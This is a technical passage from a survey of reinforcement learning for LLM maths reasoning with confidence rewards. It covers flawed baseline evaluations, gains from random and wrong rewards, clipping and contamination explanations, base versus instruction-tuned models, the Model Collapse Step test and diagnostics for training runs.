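Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found the same weakness in most of the seven popular reinforcement learning papers they checked, three of which were on confidence rewards. These papers reported much lower scores for the untrained model than official releases or standardised tests did. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when measured properly. They attribute the low scores to answer extraction, sampling temperature, limits on output length and the lack of worked examples in the prompt.

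A reader of the LessWrong post *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* objected that a better test set-up might raise the trained models' scores too. The authors agreed that all the models should be tested in one set-up, but knew of no released checkpoints they could use. Their critique therefore shows that the reported gains are unreliable, but not that they are zero.

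### Gains from random and wrong rewards

The best-known of the seven papers is also the best argument for a random-reward control. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with several rewards. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500 and gained the following:

| A rollout earns 1 if | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| it matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
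| it matches an answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it contains a non-empty answer box | 13.8 |

The coin toss contains no information about the answer, yet it produced almost three quarters of the gain that the correctness reward did. The random and wrong rewards almost never improved Llama and OLMo models. They also did little for Qwen on AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the model's training data were collected. If a combined reward raises only a Qwen model's score on MATH-500, the score could have risen for the same reason it did with the coin toss.

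Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to the model writing Python code while reasoning, without running it. Before training, 65% of the model's answers included such code, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training on any of the spurious rewards, the share with code rose to about 90% or more. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, switching every answer to code would have raised overall accuracy by 11.5 percentage points, which is only about half the gain from random rewards, so something else must have changed too.

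In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. Without clipping, the rewards' effects should cancel on average, because they are as likely to raise a rollout's probability as to lower it. A 20% limit lets a token's probability rise from 0.5 to 0.6, but only from 0.01 to 0.012, so training could strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

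Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, tested this by turning clipping off. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell when clipping was on. They also calculated that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence than the training runs, because a small consistent bias adds up over many updates while random contributions largely cancel.

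They propose instead that strong models benefit and weak ones don't. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of random rewards, before its gradients exploded at around step 150. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B made no comparable gain. Their theory measures how much of the correctness signal random rewards destroy, which on average is

$$\frac{n_c\,(G-n_c)}{G}$$

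for a group of $G$ rollouts with $n_c$ correct. But random rewards carry no signal on average, so this is just the size of the signal that correct rewards would have given. It explains why a strong model has less to lose, not why its accuracy rises.

Memorised test problems are another possible cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* argues that contamination makes results on Qwen2.5 unreliable. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 from the first 60% of each problem, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On new problems, only correct rewards produced stable gains. Chen and colleagues cite their Llama result as evidence against this explanation, but they also say that the base model and teacher used for that result both show contamination on MATH-500. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies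 differ in prompts, clipping and models.

The prompt also has a large effect. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a prompt unrelated to the task raised the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama models on random tokens with random rewards, with and without an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The two versions ended with very different accuracy, so the prompt can determine how accurate a model becomes even when the reward carries no information.

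A random-reward result from one model therefore can't be assumed to hold for another. When Zhao and colleagues gave random rewards to the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, its performance got much worse, so the effect of random rewards can't explain Intuitor's gains on that model. But in the experiments on code described earlier, random rewards did as well as confidence rewards on two models. The random-reward control has to use the same model, prompt and training settings as the run it checks.

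### Base and instruction-tuned models

Confidence training in *No Free Lunch* improved base models at first but did little for instruction-tuned ones. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues blended the two versions of a model by averaging their parameters:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = m\,\theta_{\text{instruct}} + (1-m)\,\theta_{\text{base}}$$

The base model (entropy 0.81) gained clearly from training on self-certainty, as did blends with $m$ up to 0.15 (entropy 0.49 at $m = 0.15$). The blend at $m = 0.2$ (entropy 0.44) and the fully instruction-tuned model (entropy 0.38) gained almost nothing.

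This fits their view that starting entropy determines whether a model can benefit. But blending also brings in the ability to follow instructions, which leaves the model less to learn about format, so the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. Under either explanation, a gain in an instruction-tuned model is better evidence that a combination improved reasoning than a gain in a base model, because the instruction-tuned model already knows the format.

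### Model Collapse Step

A designer can estimate how well a model will respond to reinforcement learning before starting a full set of runs. He et al. train the model on rewards from the majority vote alone and record the Model Collapse Step, the step at which reward accuracy (the agreement of those rewards with the true answers) drops below 1%. A model whose votes are mostly right should reach this step later and should also learn more from correctness rewards.

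They tested this on seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, the models lasted 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. They also trained each model on correctness for one pass through about 17,000 problems and measured its gain on AIME 2024. Models that took longer to collapse gained more. The number of steps before collapse tracked the gain more closely than the usual sampling estimate, which subtracts a model's success rate on one try from its success rate on 256.

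The test covers only seven models, and their collapse steps fall into two clusters, one at or below 22 and the other at or above 112. A designer choosing between several good models would want to rank the models within a cluster, which is much harder than telling the two clusters apart.

The seven short runs together used 1.19 billion tokens, 5.6 times fewer than the 6.66 billion used for full correctness training. The reduction is smallest for the best models because they run for more steps. At 32 problems per step, a model that lasts 195 steps uses 6,240 problems, 2.7 times fewer than a full pass, while one that fails after 14 steps uses 448, 38 times fewer.

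He et al. list the test as needing no reference answers. The training needs none, but checking the accuracy of the reward requires them for at least a sample of the problems. The test predicts the gain from correctness rewards, but nobody has shown that it predicts the gain from combining them with confidence rewards. It could still suggest how long the vote stays useful as a second reward in a given model.

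### What to log during a run

In their survey, Yang and colleagues recommend evaluating the model's ability separately from the quality of the feedback. A combined run needs both, since the total reward can rise for either reason. These measurements cover the main ways in which confidence can crowd out correctness:

| Measurement | Pattern that suggests crowding out |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out problems | Falls while the combined reward rises |
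| Confidence's share of the update | Grows, especially where all rollouts are right or all are wrong |
| Answer length | Drops or jumps although the problems are no easier or harder |
| Entropy | Moves away from its course in the correctness-only run |
| Confidence gap between right and wrong answers | Shrinks |
| Success over many samples | Falls while accuracy on one try holds steady |

If correctness is crowding out confidence instead, all these curves will follow those of the correctness-only run.

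To measure each reward's share of the gradient, the trainer can compute the gradient for one batch twice, each time with one reward's advantages set to zero, and compare the two sizes. The angle between the two gradients shows whether the rewards are pushing the model in opposite directions. Doing this every 20 updates or so adds little computation. The trainer should measure the confidence gap between right and wrong answers to the same problem.

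Success over many samples, usually called pass@$k$, is the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. With $n$ samples of which $c$ are right, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If 2 of 32 samples are right, pass@1 is 6% and pass@8 is 44%. Sharpening can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@8. When Zhang and colleagues added ConfClip to GSPO, the average success rate on AIME 2024 rose from 4.27% to 5.41%, even though the number of problems the model solved at least once fell by two, out of 30. That drop is too small to establish a real loss, but it is a reason to check for one.

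None of these signs is proof by itself. In Chen and colleagues' random-reward runs, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, and accuracy could improve either way. Training with correctness rewards also raises confidence. The signs are informative when they differ from those in a correctness-only run, which is another reason to include one.

### Diagnosing one run

ConfClip's run without reward clipping, which soon produced only wrong answers, shows how to use these measurements.

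The first step is to compare against a run without the confidence reward. GSPO with correctness rewards alone remained stable, so the confidence reward caused the collapse. Confidence fell sharply during this collapse, unlike in most, so an alarm for rising confidence would have missed it.

The reward must therefore have been reinforcing low confidence, which it does only in wrong answers. Separating the update by type of group would show how much of it came from groups without a correct answer, where nothing offsets the positive advantage of the least confident mistake. With fourteen rollouts per problem, as in ConfClip's 7-billion-parameter runs, 0.7% of groups have no correct answer if the model solves the problem 30% of the time. This rises to 23% if it solves the problem 10% of the time, and to 65% at 3%. As accuracy falls, more of the updates train the model only to be less confident,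 which lowers accuracy further.

Strict answer extraction could have started this cycle. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 32% on MATH in ConfClip's tests and 64% on MATH500 in tests by Zhao and colleagues. If the checker used in training was as strict as ConfClip's test, it would have marked every answer wrong in many groups that contained a right one.

Reward clipping prevented the collapse, but it changes the rewards in every group, so its success doesn't show which groups caused the collapse. Rerunning the unclipped version with the confidence term switched off only in all-wrong groups would test whether those groups alone were the cause. If the model still collapsed, groups with a few right answers would also be contributing.

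### Evidence from larger models

Zhao and colleagues trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on self-certainty. Qwen2.5-14B scored 77.0% on MATH500 after this training, compared with 75.8% after training on correctness. Qwen3-14B rose from 48.0% to 86.4% on GSM8K, but they did not train it on correctness for comparison. Much of that gain probably came from changes in answer format, because Qwen3-14B started well below the 67.3% scored by the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

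The experiments mixed the two rewards only at 3 billion parameters, and models with hundreds of billions are left to future work. At 14 billion, self-certainty worked as the only reward for a run of 117 steps, but this doesn't show whether adding it to correctness would help, or whether the larger model would stay stable for longer.
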